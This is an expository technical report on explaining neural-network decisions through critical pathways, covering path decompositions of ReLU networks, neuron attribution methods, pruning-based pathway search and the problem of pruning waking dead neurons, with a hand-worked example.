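# Critical pathways in neural networks: explaining a decision by the paths that produce it

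## Paths, pathways and neuron scores

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for "fox". Training adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons until the outputs are mostly right. A trained network can be very accurate but still hard to explain, because thousands of neurons or more take part in every decision.

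One way to explain a network's decision is to look for a *critical pathway*, a small part of the network that runs from input to output and accounts for its response to one particular input. The interest in pathways rather than single cells comes partly from neuroscience. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the retina detects moving objects. All motion produces excitation, but when the whole scene moves together, as it does when the eye turns, inhibition along a parallel pathway cancels that excitation. This mechanism can't be identified from the net activity of one cell.

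In this report, a *path* is a chain of connected neurons from input to output, with one neuron per layer. A *pathway* is a union of paths, and so a subnetwork. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) uses the word in the same way. Researchers who work on language models usually call a pathway a *circuit*.

### The output as a sum over paths

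Much of the theory concerns networks whose neurons apply the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, sums the products, adds its own constant (the *bias*) and applies the ReLU. The result, the neuron's *activation*, goes to the next layer. The output neuron normally does the same without the ReLU.

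For any one input, then, each ReLU works as a switch. Either the neuron passes on its sum h unchanged or it passes on nothing, so ReLU(h) = g × h, where the gate g is 1 if h is positive and 0 otherwise. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, use this to unfold a whole network: put the formula for the first layer into the formula for the second, put that into the third, and multiply out the brackets. With two hidden layers the result is

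y = Σᵢⱼₖ xᵢ wᵢⱼ wⱼₖ wₖ gⱼ gₖ + Σⱼₖ bⱼ wⱼₖ wₖ gⱼ gₖ + Σₖ bₖ wₖ gₖ + b

where i runs over the inputs, j over the first hidden layer and k over the second, the w's are weights and the b's are biases. Each term in the first sum belongs to one path. It is the input at the start of the path, times the weights along it, times the gates it passes through. The remaining terms are the biases, which enter partway and travel on to the output in the same manner. Verbockhaven (2026), in *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*, makes the bookkeeping neater by treating each bias as an extra input whose value is always 1, so that bias terms become paths too.

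A path's term is the input value where the path starts, multiplied by the weights along it, and a single closed gate makes that term zero. A path is *active* when all its gates are open. For a fixed input, the output of a ReLU network is exactly the sum of the terms of its active paths, plus the bias terms. Only the input values and the set of open gates change from one input to the next.

A network small enough to work out by hand will serve as the running example. It has one input, x = 1, and no biases:

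a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x), u = ReLU(a), v = ReLU(a − 2b), y = u + v

So a = 1, b = 1, u = 1, v = ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 and y = 1. A neuron is *dead* for an input if its activation on that input is zero, as v's is here. There are three paths, because b has no connection to u.

| Path | Product of weights | Gates | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → a → u → y | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | both open | 1 |
| x → a → v → y | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | v closed | 0 |
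| x → b → v → y | 1 × (−2) × 1 = −2 | v closed | 0 |

The values add up to 1, as they must. Although b has an activation of 1 and lies on no active path, it still matters because its weight of −2 keeps v's gate closed. The sum over active paths correctly explains the output given the gates, but not why each gate is open or closed.

Lim and colleagues work through a slightly more complex example, with two inputs and with biases. At the input (1, 4), one path contributes −x₁ + x₂ = 3 and another contributes −x₁ − x₂ + 4 = −1. A bias in the second hidden layer adds 2 and the output's own bias subtracts 1, so the total is 3. They argue for keeping the paths separate because merging them cancels x₂ from the formula, although it enters both paths. They then explain the decision by the first path alone, because it agrees with the network's answer. This is more questionable, since the −1 is as much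 a part of the output as the 3.

Another reason to take the product along a path seriously is that individual weights can change without changing the function the network computes. If we double the weight from x to a and halve both weights that leave a, a's activation becomes 2, but the network still computes the same function. Such rescaling can change individual weights by any amount, yet it leaves every path product unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) builds on this symmetry.

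### Why nobody lists them all

In a fully connected network, where each neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, the number of paths is the product of the layer sizes. One of the networks in Liu and colleagues' paper classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels using three hidden layers of 128 neurons. It is small by current standards, but it has 784 × 128³ paths to each output score, or about 1.6 billion. A single neuron in the first hidden layer has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to one output. With twelve hidden layers of the same width, the network would have about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths to each output.

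One can count the paths in a less regular network by setting every weight and every input to 1 and running the network once. Each path then contributes exactly 1, so the output is the number of paths. In the running example, this gives a = b = u = 1, v = 2 and y = 3. Lebeurrier and colleagues report such counts for several classifiers of 32-by-32-pixel images.

| Network | Parameters | Paths |
|---|---|---|
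| Three hidden layers of 500 neurons | 2.0 million | 3.84 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 2.24 × 10⁵³ |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 5.89 × 10⁵⁴ |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.64 × 10¹³⁶ |

A computer that listed a billion paths a second would need a little over an hour for the first network and about 10³⁶ years for ResNet-18. The number of parameters is a poor guide to the number of paths, since VGG-16 has more than five times as many parameters as ResNet-50 but vastly fewer paths.

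Dead neurons reduce the number of paths to consider, but the number of active paths is still multiplied at each layer by the number of active neurons there. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a small example in which three active neurons in one layer and two in the next make six active paths. If half the neurons in each hidden layer of the digit reader were dead, more than 200 million active paths would remain. A practical method therefore has to score something smaller than a path, or find the strong paths without examining the rest.

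### Scores for single neurons

The most common shortcut is *neuron attribution*, which gives each neuron one number for its effect on the output, regardless of the path the effect takes. Several methods can compute this number, and they give different results on the running example.

The most direct is *ablation*: replace the neuron's activation with some other value, let the later layers recompute, and see what happens to the output. Writing F for the output and aⱼ for the activation of neuron j, the effect is

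F(x) − F(x; aⱼ ← r)

where the replacement r may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the neuron's value on another input. Ablate a to zero in the example and both u and v are zero, so y falls from 1 to 0 and the effect is 1. Ablate b and v comes on, y rises to 2, and the effect is −1. (That a removal can switch on a dead neuron is what gets pruning methods into trouble.) Khakzar and colleagues call the size of this change, without its sign, the marginal contribution.

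Any such replacement requires a *baseline*, a reference input or activation that stands for "nothing there". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for picture classifiers. Khakzar and colleagues think zero is easier to justify for a hidden neuron than for a pixel, because a black pixel can be part of the picture, whereas a ReLU neuron with zero activation indicates that its feature is missing. The choice of baseline determines what is being explained. In the running example, a baseline of x′ = 0 means explaining why y is 1 and not 0, while x′ = 0.5 means explaining only the rise from 0.5 to 1.

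Ablation needs a fresh run for every neuron. *Gradient times activation* is far cheaper:

aⱼ × ∂F/∂aⱼ

The gradient ∂F/∂aⱼ is the rate at which the output changes as aⱼ changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron. For a, the score is 1 × 1 = 1. For b, it is 1 × 0 = 0, because v is well below its threshold and a tiny change in b doesn't affect the output. In a ReLU network, the score equals the total value of all active paths through j, because the activation is the sum of everything that arrives at j along active stretches, and the gradient is the sum of the weight products along the active stretches from j to the output. However, the score can be a poor estimate of the effect of ablation, which for b is −1 rather than 0.

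The trouble is that a gradient is local. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output it plainly produced. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

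For f at x = 2, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. Its average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

The same method works for a hidden layer if one moves the layer's activations instead of the input. In the running example, suppose a and b increase together from 0 to 1. Then a − 2b is never positive, so v stays off and the scores are 1 for a and 0 for b. These scores depend on a and b moving together. If a stayed at 1 while b alone went from 0 to 1, v would be on until b reached ½, and b's score would be −2 × ½ = −1, the same as its ablation effect.

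The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. It is a neuron's average effect over all the combinations of other neurons to which one could add it:

φⱼ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [F(C ∪ {j}) − F(C)]

Here n is the number of neurons in the layer, C runs over the sets of neurons that do not contain j, and F(C) is the output when only the neurons in C keep their activations and the others are at the baseline. (The formula in Khakzar and colleagues has n in the denominator where n! belongs.) For the layer with a and b, the output is 0 with neither, 2 with a alone, 0 with b alone and 1 with both. Adding a changes the output by 2 if b is absent and by 1 if b is present, so a gets 1.5 on average. Adding b changes it by 0 or −1, so b gets −0.5. Computing these scores exactly is impractical for large layers, because each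 neuron in a layer of 128 can be added to 2¹²⁷ different sets of other neurons.

What the Shapley value and integrated gradients have in common is *completeness*. The contributions cⱼ add up exactly to the difference from the baseline:

Σⱼ cⱼ = F(x) − F(x′)

In the running example the right-hand side is 1 − 0 = 1.

| Neuron | Ablation to zero | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
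|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum for the layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation fails the test in the first layer. Gradient times activation passes only because this network has no biases, and it fails on the flat function above. The other two methods give (1, 0) and (1.5, −0.5), which are both complete, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, the Shapley value splits it equally, and they find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. In the running example, it is reasonable to say either that b does nothing or that it holds the output down. None of the columns shows the route, because a has a single score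 for two paths, one active and one blocked at v.

### A second meaning of "path"

In the literature on integrated gradients, "path" refers to the straight line in the formula above, x′ + α(x − x′), which runs through the space of possible inputs. Each point on this line is a complete input, such as the same photograph at 40% of its brightness, and the whole network processes it. A path through the network, by contrast, is a list of neurons, such as x → a → u → y.

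In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), a "path function" is a curve from baseline to input, as is the path in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025). Replacing the straight line with another curve changes the scores but keeps them complete. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry, since it is the only single curve that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Some methods combine both meanings of "path" by scoring a chain of neurons according to its total effect along a line of inputs. Below, "path" always means a chain of neurons, and "the straight line" means the line from baseline to input.

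### What "critical pathway" can mean

Papers that claim to have found a critical pathway may have found any of three different objects. (Whether the find is faithful, in the sense that it reflects what the network computes, is a matter for tests that remove or keep it.)

Khakzar and colleagues look for a set of neurons, and the pathway consists of every path that uses only neurons in that set. This suits someone who wants to know which neurons the response depends on. The usual measure of a pathway's size is *sparsity*, the share of neurons removed, so a pathway at 90% sparsity keeps one neuron in ten.

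A set of edges is finer than a set of neurons. In the running example, keeping the neurons a, u and v also keeps both connections out of a, but selecting edges makes it possible to keep a → u and drop a → v. A set of edges therefore shows which connections the influence travels through. Circuits in language models are normally sets of edges between components larger than neurons.

The third object is a ranked list of single paths, which Liu and colleagues compute. It shows which paths contribute most and whether each raises or lowers the output. An edge set cannot always show this. Suppose one strong path passes from p through neuron c to q, and another from r through c to s. A list can include only these two paths, but any set of edges that contains both also contains the paths from p through c to s and from r through c to q, however weak those are.

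The percentage of neurons kept is not the same as the percentage of paths kept. Keeping a tenth of the neurons in each of three hidden layers keeps about a thousandth of the paths, which in the digit reader is still well over a million for each output.

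## Pathways chosen to keep the output unchanged

A critical pathway can be defined as the smallest set of neurons that still produces the network's original response to one input when all the other neurons are removed. Engineers have long *pruned* networks like this to make them smaller and faster, but those networks still have to work on every input. Much more of the network can be removed when only one response has to be preserved.

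Khakzar and colleagues write this *pruning objective* as

min over m of L( F(x), F(x; m ⊙ a) ), with Σⱼ mⱼ ≤ κ

Each mⱼ is 1 if neuron j is kept and 0 if it is removed, and m ⊙ a multiplies every activation by its mⱼ. The loss L measures how far the pruned network's response is from the original network's, and κ is the maximum number of neurons that can be kept. The smallest pathway is the one at the lowest κ that keeps the loss close to zero.

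Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ possible masks m, and each mⱼ must be either 0 or 1, so gradient descent can't improve a mask in small steps. Practical methods either remove a few neurons at a time or let the mask take values between 0 and 1.

### Distillation Guided Routing

Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), let the mask vary continuously. Their method, Distillation Guided Routing, works on convolutional networks, which process images. Each layer of such a network consists of *channels*, and a channel is a grid of neurons that all respond to the same pattern, each at a different place in the image. The method gives each channel one number, a control gate λ, and multiplies the channel's whole output by it. A gate of 0 removes the channel, a gate of 1 leaves it alone and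 a gate above 1 amplifies it. (These gates come on top of the ReLU gates g.)

For a single image, the method looks for the gates that minimise

−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σₖ λₖ, with every λₖ ≥ 0 and γ = 0.05

Here pᵢ is the probability the full network gives to class i, and qᵢ is the probability the gated network gives to it. The first sum is the *cross-entropy*, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The second is an *L1 penalty*, which adds 0.05 per unit of gate and so drives a gate to zero unless the prediction depends on it. The method doesn't use the correct label, so if the network mistakes a fox for a dog, it looks for the pathway behind "dog". Wang and colleagues rule out negative gates because these would reverse the sign of a channel's output and disturb the later layers in ways that have little to do with the original network.

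The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the full network on the image and record its probabilities and its top class.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Take one step of gradient descent on the gates, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. Raise any negative gate to 0 and lower any gate above 10 to 10.
4. If the top class is still the original one and the objective is the lowest so far, save the gates.
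5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the same image until there have been 30 steps. The channels whose saved gates are above zero are the critical ones. If no step kept the top class, leave every gate at 1.

At the start, the gated network is the full network, so the cross-entropy is already at its minimum and has no gradient. The first step therefore shrinks every gate by 0.005. The cross-entropy begins to counteract the penalty on some gates only after the shrinking has changed the probabilities. If nothing counteracts the penalty on a gate, the gate goes from 1 to 0 in 29 steps, so 30 steps are only just enough to close it.

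The penalty also largely decides which gates the method saves. VGG-16, the image classifier in the main experiments, has about 4,000 channels, so the penalty starts at about 200, while the cross-entropy of a uniform guess among 1,000 classes is only 6.9. In practice, the solution with the lowest loss will therefore be close to the one with the smallest sum of gate values that still gives the original top class.

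Wang and colleagues ran the method on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes. On average it kept 13.5% of VGG-16's channels. (They call this share the sparsity, but this report uses the word for the share removed, which is 86.5%.) They repeated the experiment on two other classifiers in the supplementary material. The table gives the top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-rated classes.

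| Network | Channels kept | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.4% | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 | 13.5% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |

Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-rated class, is the same before and after, but this isn't evidence for the method because step 4 guarantees it. The top-5 figures are slightly more informative because they show that the pathway also roughly preserves the network's second- and third-ranked classes, which the cross-entropy encourages but does not guarantee.

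For comparison, Wang and colleagues removed the channels with the smallest weights, or those with the weakest activations, 2% at a time until the top class changed. On VGG-16, these simpler methods still had 89.2% and 88.8% of the channels, respectively, when they stopped. The gates kept far fewer, but the comparison is biased towards them. The simpler methods stop at the first change of class and cannot adjust the remaining channels, whereas a gate can rise above 1 to make up for what is missing. This adjustment also weakens the explanation. If the surviving channels have gates of 0.5 and 1.2, the pathway is a retuned version of part of the network, and its neurons pass on different amounts than they did in the original run.

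### The removal test and its missing control

A pathway that is sufficient on its own might still be unnecessary, because the rest of the network could produce the same output without it. Wang and colleagues therefore also disabled critical channels in the full network, leaving all the others unchanged. On VGG-16, disabling the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.8 percentage points, from 70.8% to about 37%, and top-5 accuracy by 26.9 points. These were only 0.13% of all channels, or five or six per image. Disabling all the critical channels reduced accuracy nearly to zero.

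They also ran the test in the opposite order, with the smallest gates first, and repeated both orders on AlexNet and ResNet-50. Neither the paper nor the supplement reports a random control, which would disable the same number of channels chosen at random. Disabling five or six random channels seems unlikely to cause a 34-point drop. The fall to nearly zero is harder to interpret, because it comes from disabling more than an eighth of the channels, and nobody knows how disabling any other eighth would affect VGG-16. Disabling the most active channels would be a second useful control. If that did as much damage, there would be little reason to run 30 steps of optimisation on every image.

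There is separate evidence that the gates reflect the image. When Wang and colleagues grouped images by their gates, images of the same class were close together in the later layers. Within a class, the gates separated side views of a fish from photographs of anglers holding one up. For 100 classes, they asked crowd workers whether images grouped by gates or by ordinary activations looked more consistent. The workers preferred the gates in 52% of comparisons and the activations in 22%, and saw no difference in the rest. The gates of manipulated images also differ from those of normal ones, which helps detect attacks. However, a pathway can vary systematically with the image without being the route by which the full network reached its answer.

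### Waking a dead neuron

Khakzar and colleagues (2021) argued that pruning can select a pathway that the full network did not use. Removing a neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, which may activate neurons that were inactive in the full network. The pruned network can then produce the same output through these newly active neurons.

The running example, which is small enough to check by hand, has a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x), u = ReLU(a), v = ReLU(a − 2b) and y = u + v. Here is what happens at x = 1 when we keep only some of the four neurons.

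| Neurons kept | a | b | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, u | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, v | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, u, v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a, b, v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single neuron can reproduce the output, and only two pairs can. The pair a and u is the route that was active in the full network. The pair a and v has the same size and also has zero loss, so the pruning objective ranks the two equally. But v contributed nothing to the original output and becomes active only because b has been removed. In the full network, v receives x − 2x when x is positive, which is negative, and 0 for any other x, so it is inactive on every input. The pair a and v therefore reproduces the output through a route that the full network never uses.

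In the example, the objective also gives no reason to keep b. In the full network b is active and keeps v off, but removing b and v together makes the pathway two neurons smaller without changing the output. More generally, if one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged. The smallest sufficient pathway will tend to omit such pairs, although both neurons may be strongly active in the full network.

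To show that this can happen in a real classifier, Khakzar and colleagues built a pruning algorithm that scores each neuron by |aⱼ × ∂F/∂aⱼ|, the gradient-times-activation estimate of how much the output would change without it. The algorithm removes the neuron with the lowest score, recomputes the scores and repeats until few enough neurons remain. It deliberately departs from standard pruning by never removing a neuron that is currently dead. Dead neurons have a score of zero and would normally be removed first. Here they stay in the network while active neurons are removed, and some of the dead ones become active.

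In the running example, b goes first because it is active but has a score of 0. Now v comes on and y rises to 2. The neurons u and v have the same score of 1, and if the algorithm happens to remove u, only a and v remain. (The pseudocode in the paper exempts every neuron with a score of zero, which would spare b as well. The description in words exempts only dead neurons, and it is the version that works here.)

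### Dead neurons in the pathways of a real network

Khakzar and colleagues applied several methods to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images and counted the neurons in each pathway that had been dead in the full network. At 90% sparsity, about 69% of the neurons in the greedy algorithm's pathways were originally dead, compared with about 8% for Distillation Guided Routing with gates that start at 1, as in Wang and colleagues' version. Every pruning method they tried selected some dead neurons at 80%, 90% and 99% sparsity.

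The 69% comes from an algorithm designed to go wrong. It shows that a pathway can satisfy the objective on a large network and still consist mostly of neurons that were silent before pruning, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary pruning goes wrong. The 8% is the relevant figure for the published method. It means that roughly one neuron in twelve doesn't belong in the pathway, which is a flaw but not a complete failure. A count of neurons doesn't measure their influence, so the neurons that pruning activated could carry much more or much less than 8% of the pruned network's response.

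Khakzar and colleagues also measured the overlap between different methods' pathways using the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of neurons two pathways share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the pairs {a, u} and {a, v}, it is 1/3. On VGG-16, the routing pathways with gates that started at 1 resembled those obtained by ranking neurons by their contribution, a method that never selects a dead neuron. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the resemblance largely disappeared. On a conference poster about the work, they state that the pathways of different pruning methods do not overlap, and conclude that many pathways satisfy the objective.

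In their third test, they looked at what each pathway responds to. They froze the network's weights, restricted the network to one pathway, and adjusted an image by gradient descent to maximize the network's response. For a photograph of figs, the unrestricted network produced generic fig-like features. When restricted to all the neurons that had been active on the photograph, it produced something like the photograph. At 98% sparsity, the pathways chosen by contribution produced the figs without the rest of the scene, while most of the pruned pathways produced images resembling noise. The exception was again routing with gates that started at 1. In a similar test on a photograph of a bird, the top neuron of the contribution-based pathways responded to the bird's eye, and the top neuron of that routing method responded to feathers. The top neurons of the other pruning methods responded to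 patterns unrelated to the photograph.

The images are weaker evidence than they look, although they show the difference clearly. A list of the neurons that were active on a photograph roughly describes that photograph, because it records which patterns occurred and, in a convolutional layer, where, so it isn't surprising that the figs can be recovered from it. The noise from the other pathways does show that their neurons have little to do with the input, but a clear picture of figs doesn't establish that the network's decision depended on the neurons used to produce it.

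### Why starting the gates at 1 helps

A defender of Distillation Guided Routing can reply that the objection applies much more strongly to the objective than to the method. Khakzar and colleagues largely accept this. They say that when the gates start at 1, the pathway stays close to the originally active neurons, and that this explains why Wang and colleagues found meaningful pathways. Wang and colleagues chose that starting value without discussing it.

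The running example suggests why the starting value matters so much. With gates on a and b, the neuron v receives λₐ − 2λ_b. If both gates start at 1, v is off, and neither b's gate nor v's affects the output. The penalty therefore shrinks both of them, while the cross-entropy, or whatever loss replaces it, keeps the gates of a and u high. Eventually b's gate falls below half of a's and v turns on, but by then v's own gate has also fallen to about a half, which gives u an advantage. If the gates instead start at random values between 0 and 1, there is a one in four chance that b's gate is already less than half of a's. Then v is on from the first step, and the optimisation does not take into account that v was off in the full network.

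This does defend the method as Wang and colleagues ran it, but the defence depends on the starting point and the short run of 30 steps, because a and v would satisfy the objective equally well. A longer optimisation, or one with a heavier penalty, would not be guaranteed to stay near the active neurons.

Holding each removed neuron at its original activation, instead of setting it to zero, would prevent inactive neurons from turning on. In the example, b would stay at 1 and v would stay off. But the output would also stay at 1 whichever neurons were removed, so every pathway, even an empty one, would satisfy the objective perfectly.

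A better fix is to keep the zeros but also hold at zero every neuron that was dead in the full network. The pair a and u passes this check because y is still 1. The pair a and v fails because v is now held at zero, so y falls to 0.

### The same problem in other interventions

Like pruning, other ways of changing a network's internal state to learn how it works can activate silent parts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *hidden pathway* for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention.

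Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units whose sum decides between class A and class B. On natural examples of A, either the first or the second unit is on, and on natural examples of B all three are off. To find what separates the classes, a researcher might take the average activations for A, subtract those for B, and add the difference to an example of B. In one of the two cases they consider, this raises the score from 0 to 0.5 and changes the decision to A, but the whole increase comes from the third unit, which is off on every natural example of either class. When they move the altered activations back into the range that natural examples of A span, the third unit goes off and the decision no longer changes.

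One safeguard they suggest is to audit ReLU patterns by comparing which units are on with and without the intervention. Khakzar and colleagues perform such an audit when they count dead neurons, but their standard is stricter. They object to any neuron that was inactive on the image in question, even if it is often active on others. In the running example, v fails both standards.

To study how often hidden pathways mislead researchers in practice, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added artificial ones to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. A typical added unit computes ReLU(s − t), where s depends on the model's activations and the threshold t is slightly above the highest value s reaches on any test prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on every test prompt, and the model behaves as before. Liu and Chen can switch the added units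 off, so they know exactly which interventions depend on them.

Liu and Chen found that optimisation selects such units. One of their methods learns which direction in the activations to swap between two prompts to change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". When they trained it on models with added units that left their normal range, more than half of the effect came through the added units in 81% to 100% of its successes on this task. Optimising for the right output can select any route that produces it, and pruning has the same weakness.

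The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons being outside their natural range. In the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one task with one variant of the method, which Liu and Chen had prevented from using the direction that carries the genuine signal. Their check also works poorly for pathways where each neuron stays within its natural range but the combination is unnatural.

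The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't transfer to pruning, because they come from interventions that change the activations at one point in the model, while pruning at 90% sparsity silences nine out of ten neurons. The 8% from VGG-16 is a closer guide for pruned pathways, though it comes from a much older network.

### Whether silence carries information

The objection assumes that a dead neuron plays no part in the response. Khakzar and colleagues support this assumption with a short proof that a dead neuron's Shapley value is zero. With a baseline of zero, the neuron has the same activation whether one adds it or leaves it out, so adding it never changes the output.

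The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on using zero as the baseline. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 2 and feeds the score for "fox" with a weight of −1. If the neuron is dead on a particular photograph, meaning its activation is zero, the score is 2 higher than it would be at the neuron's average activation. The neuron therefore contributed 2 relative to its average, though it contributed nothing relative to zero.

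There is now good evidence that trained networks use silence in this way. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies *encoded absences*, cases where a neuron's activation falls when some concept is present. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and a positive input from somewhere else, so that it is active when the concept is missing. Neuron v in the running example has this structure, with a positive input from a and a negative one from b.

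One small experiment used a network trained to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. Training gave the output for "no green pixel" a positive connection from a channel that detects red and blue and a negative connection from one that detects green. On an image without green, the green channel's inactivity determines the answer.

They then tested classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the final layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each, and measured the activation again. Some patches were random, and others came from the images that activated the channel most or least.

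| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowers the average activation by 10%, while a patch from the least activating images lowers it by 68%. The random patches have similar hard edges, so the larger drop isn't just an effect of pasting in a patch. A channel can therefore be nearly inactive because the image contains something that suppresses it, not only because its own pattern is missing. Hesse and colleagues show three channels where the suppressing patterns come from a closely related class. For example, one channel important for recognising border collies is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

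In a further experiment, Hesse and colleagues showed that the absence of a feature can affect the final decision. They trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, had a colourful patch beside it. They used a standard correction that penalises the network for relying on the patch when it predicts "benign". The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% of those with a patch added. It had been using the absence of a patch as part of its evidence for "malignant". When they extended the correction to the "malignant" output, recognition of malignant lesions with a patch rose to 43%.

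So the general premise is too strong, since a dead neuron can matter to a decision because it is dead. The pathway through a and v is still flawed, because v sends nothing to the output in the full network but sends 1 in the pruned one. Pruning therefore replaces any information carried by v's inactivity with activity that never occurred in the full network. The dead neurons that matter are instead a problem for the alternative that Khakzar and colleagues propose, which is to rank neurons by their contribution measured from zero. This keeps neurons that only become active after pruning out of the pathway, but it also leaves out every neuron that affected the decision by being inactive.

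## Pathways chosen by neuron contribution

As an alternative to pruning, Khakzar and colleagues score every neuron in the intact network and keep those with the highest scores. Because no neurons are removed before scoring, dead neurons cannot become active during the selection. They propose two scores, one based on gradient times activation and the other on integrated gradients.

*NeuronMCT* ("marginal contribution Taylor") is the size of gradient times activation:

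cⱼ = |aⱼ × ∂F/∂aⱼ|

The greedy pruning algorithm uses the same score, but recomputes it after every removal.

*NeuronIntGrad* replaces the slope at the neuron's present activation with the average slope while the neuron's whole layer shrinks to zero:

cⱼ = aⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aⱼ dα

Here a stands for all the activations in j's layer. (The formula in the paper multiplies only aⱼ by α, as if the other neurons stayed put. But Khakzar and colleagues rely on completeness, which holds only if the whole layer moves.)

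NeuronMCT ignores the sign of a neuron's effect, so a neuron that lowers the "fox" score by 5 ranks as high as one that raises it by 5. NeuronIntGrad keeps the sign, and the selection rule selects every neuron whose score is above a threshold. Taken literally, this ranks a neuron with a strong negative effect last, below dead neurons. One proof in the appendix uses the absolute value instead, so the intended rule is unclear.

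### One ranking for the whole network

After scoring every hidden neuron, the method ranks them all together, regardless of layer, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Khakzar and colleagues mostly keep 10% of the neurons in VGG-16 and 30% of those in ResNet-50.

A single list only makes sense if scores from different layers are comparable. For NeuronIntGrad, Khakzar and colleagues point to completeness, which means that the scores in each layer add up to F(x) − F(aˡ ← 0), the difference between the actual output and the output with that layer set to zero. Every score is therefore a share of the output. For NeuronMCT, they argue that each score estimates a change in the output, which is the same quantity in every layer.

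The scores have the same units in every layer, but the layers have different numbers of neurons. In a network without biases, the scores in each layer add up to the same total. VGG-16's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, counting each position in each channel, and its last hidden layer has 4,096, so the average NeuronIntGrad score would be nearly 800 times higher in the last hidden layer than in the first. Biases make the totals differ between layers, which complicates the comparison but doesn't remove the problem. A single ranked list of neurons from all layers can include most of a narrow layer and very little of a wide one, partly because the wide layer's total is split among more neurons.

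Both scores are attractive mainly because they take little compute. Ablating the neurons in VGG-16 one at a time would take more than 13 million runs for a single image, whereas NeuronMCT takes one run, and Khakzar and colleagues use 50 for NeuronIntGrad.

In the last hidden layer, the extra runs add nothing but the sign. The output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the slope for neuron k is its weight wₖ at every point on the way to zero, and both scores equal wₖaₖ apart from the sign. In earlier layers, there are more ReLUs between the neuron and the output, and some may switch on or off as the activations shrink, which can change the slope. Khakzar and colleagues' measurements on VGG-16 fit this: the pathways from the two scores overlap increasingly towards the output, and most of the disagreement comes from the early layers.

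### Neurons that keep others silent

In the running example, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x), u = ReLU(a), v = ReLU(a − 2b), y = u + v and x = 1. Both methods score a and u at 1 and b and v at 0. The resulting pathway is a and u, the route that was active in the full network. Pruning did not distinguish this pathway from a and v.

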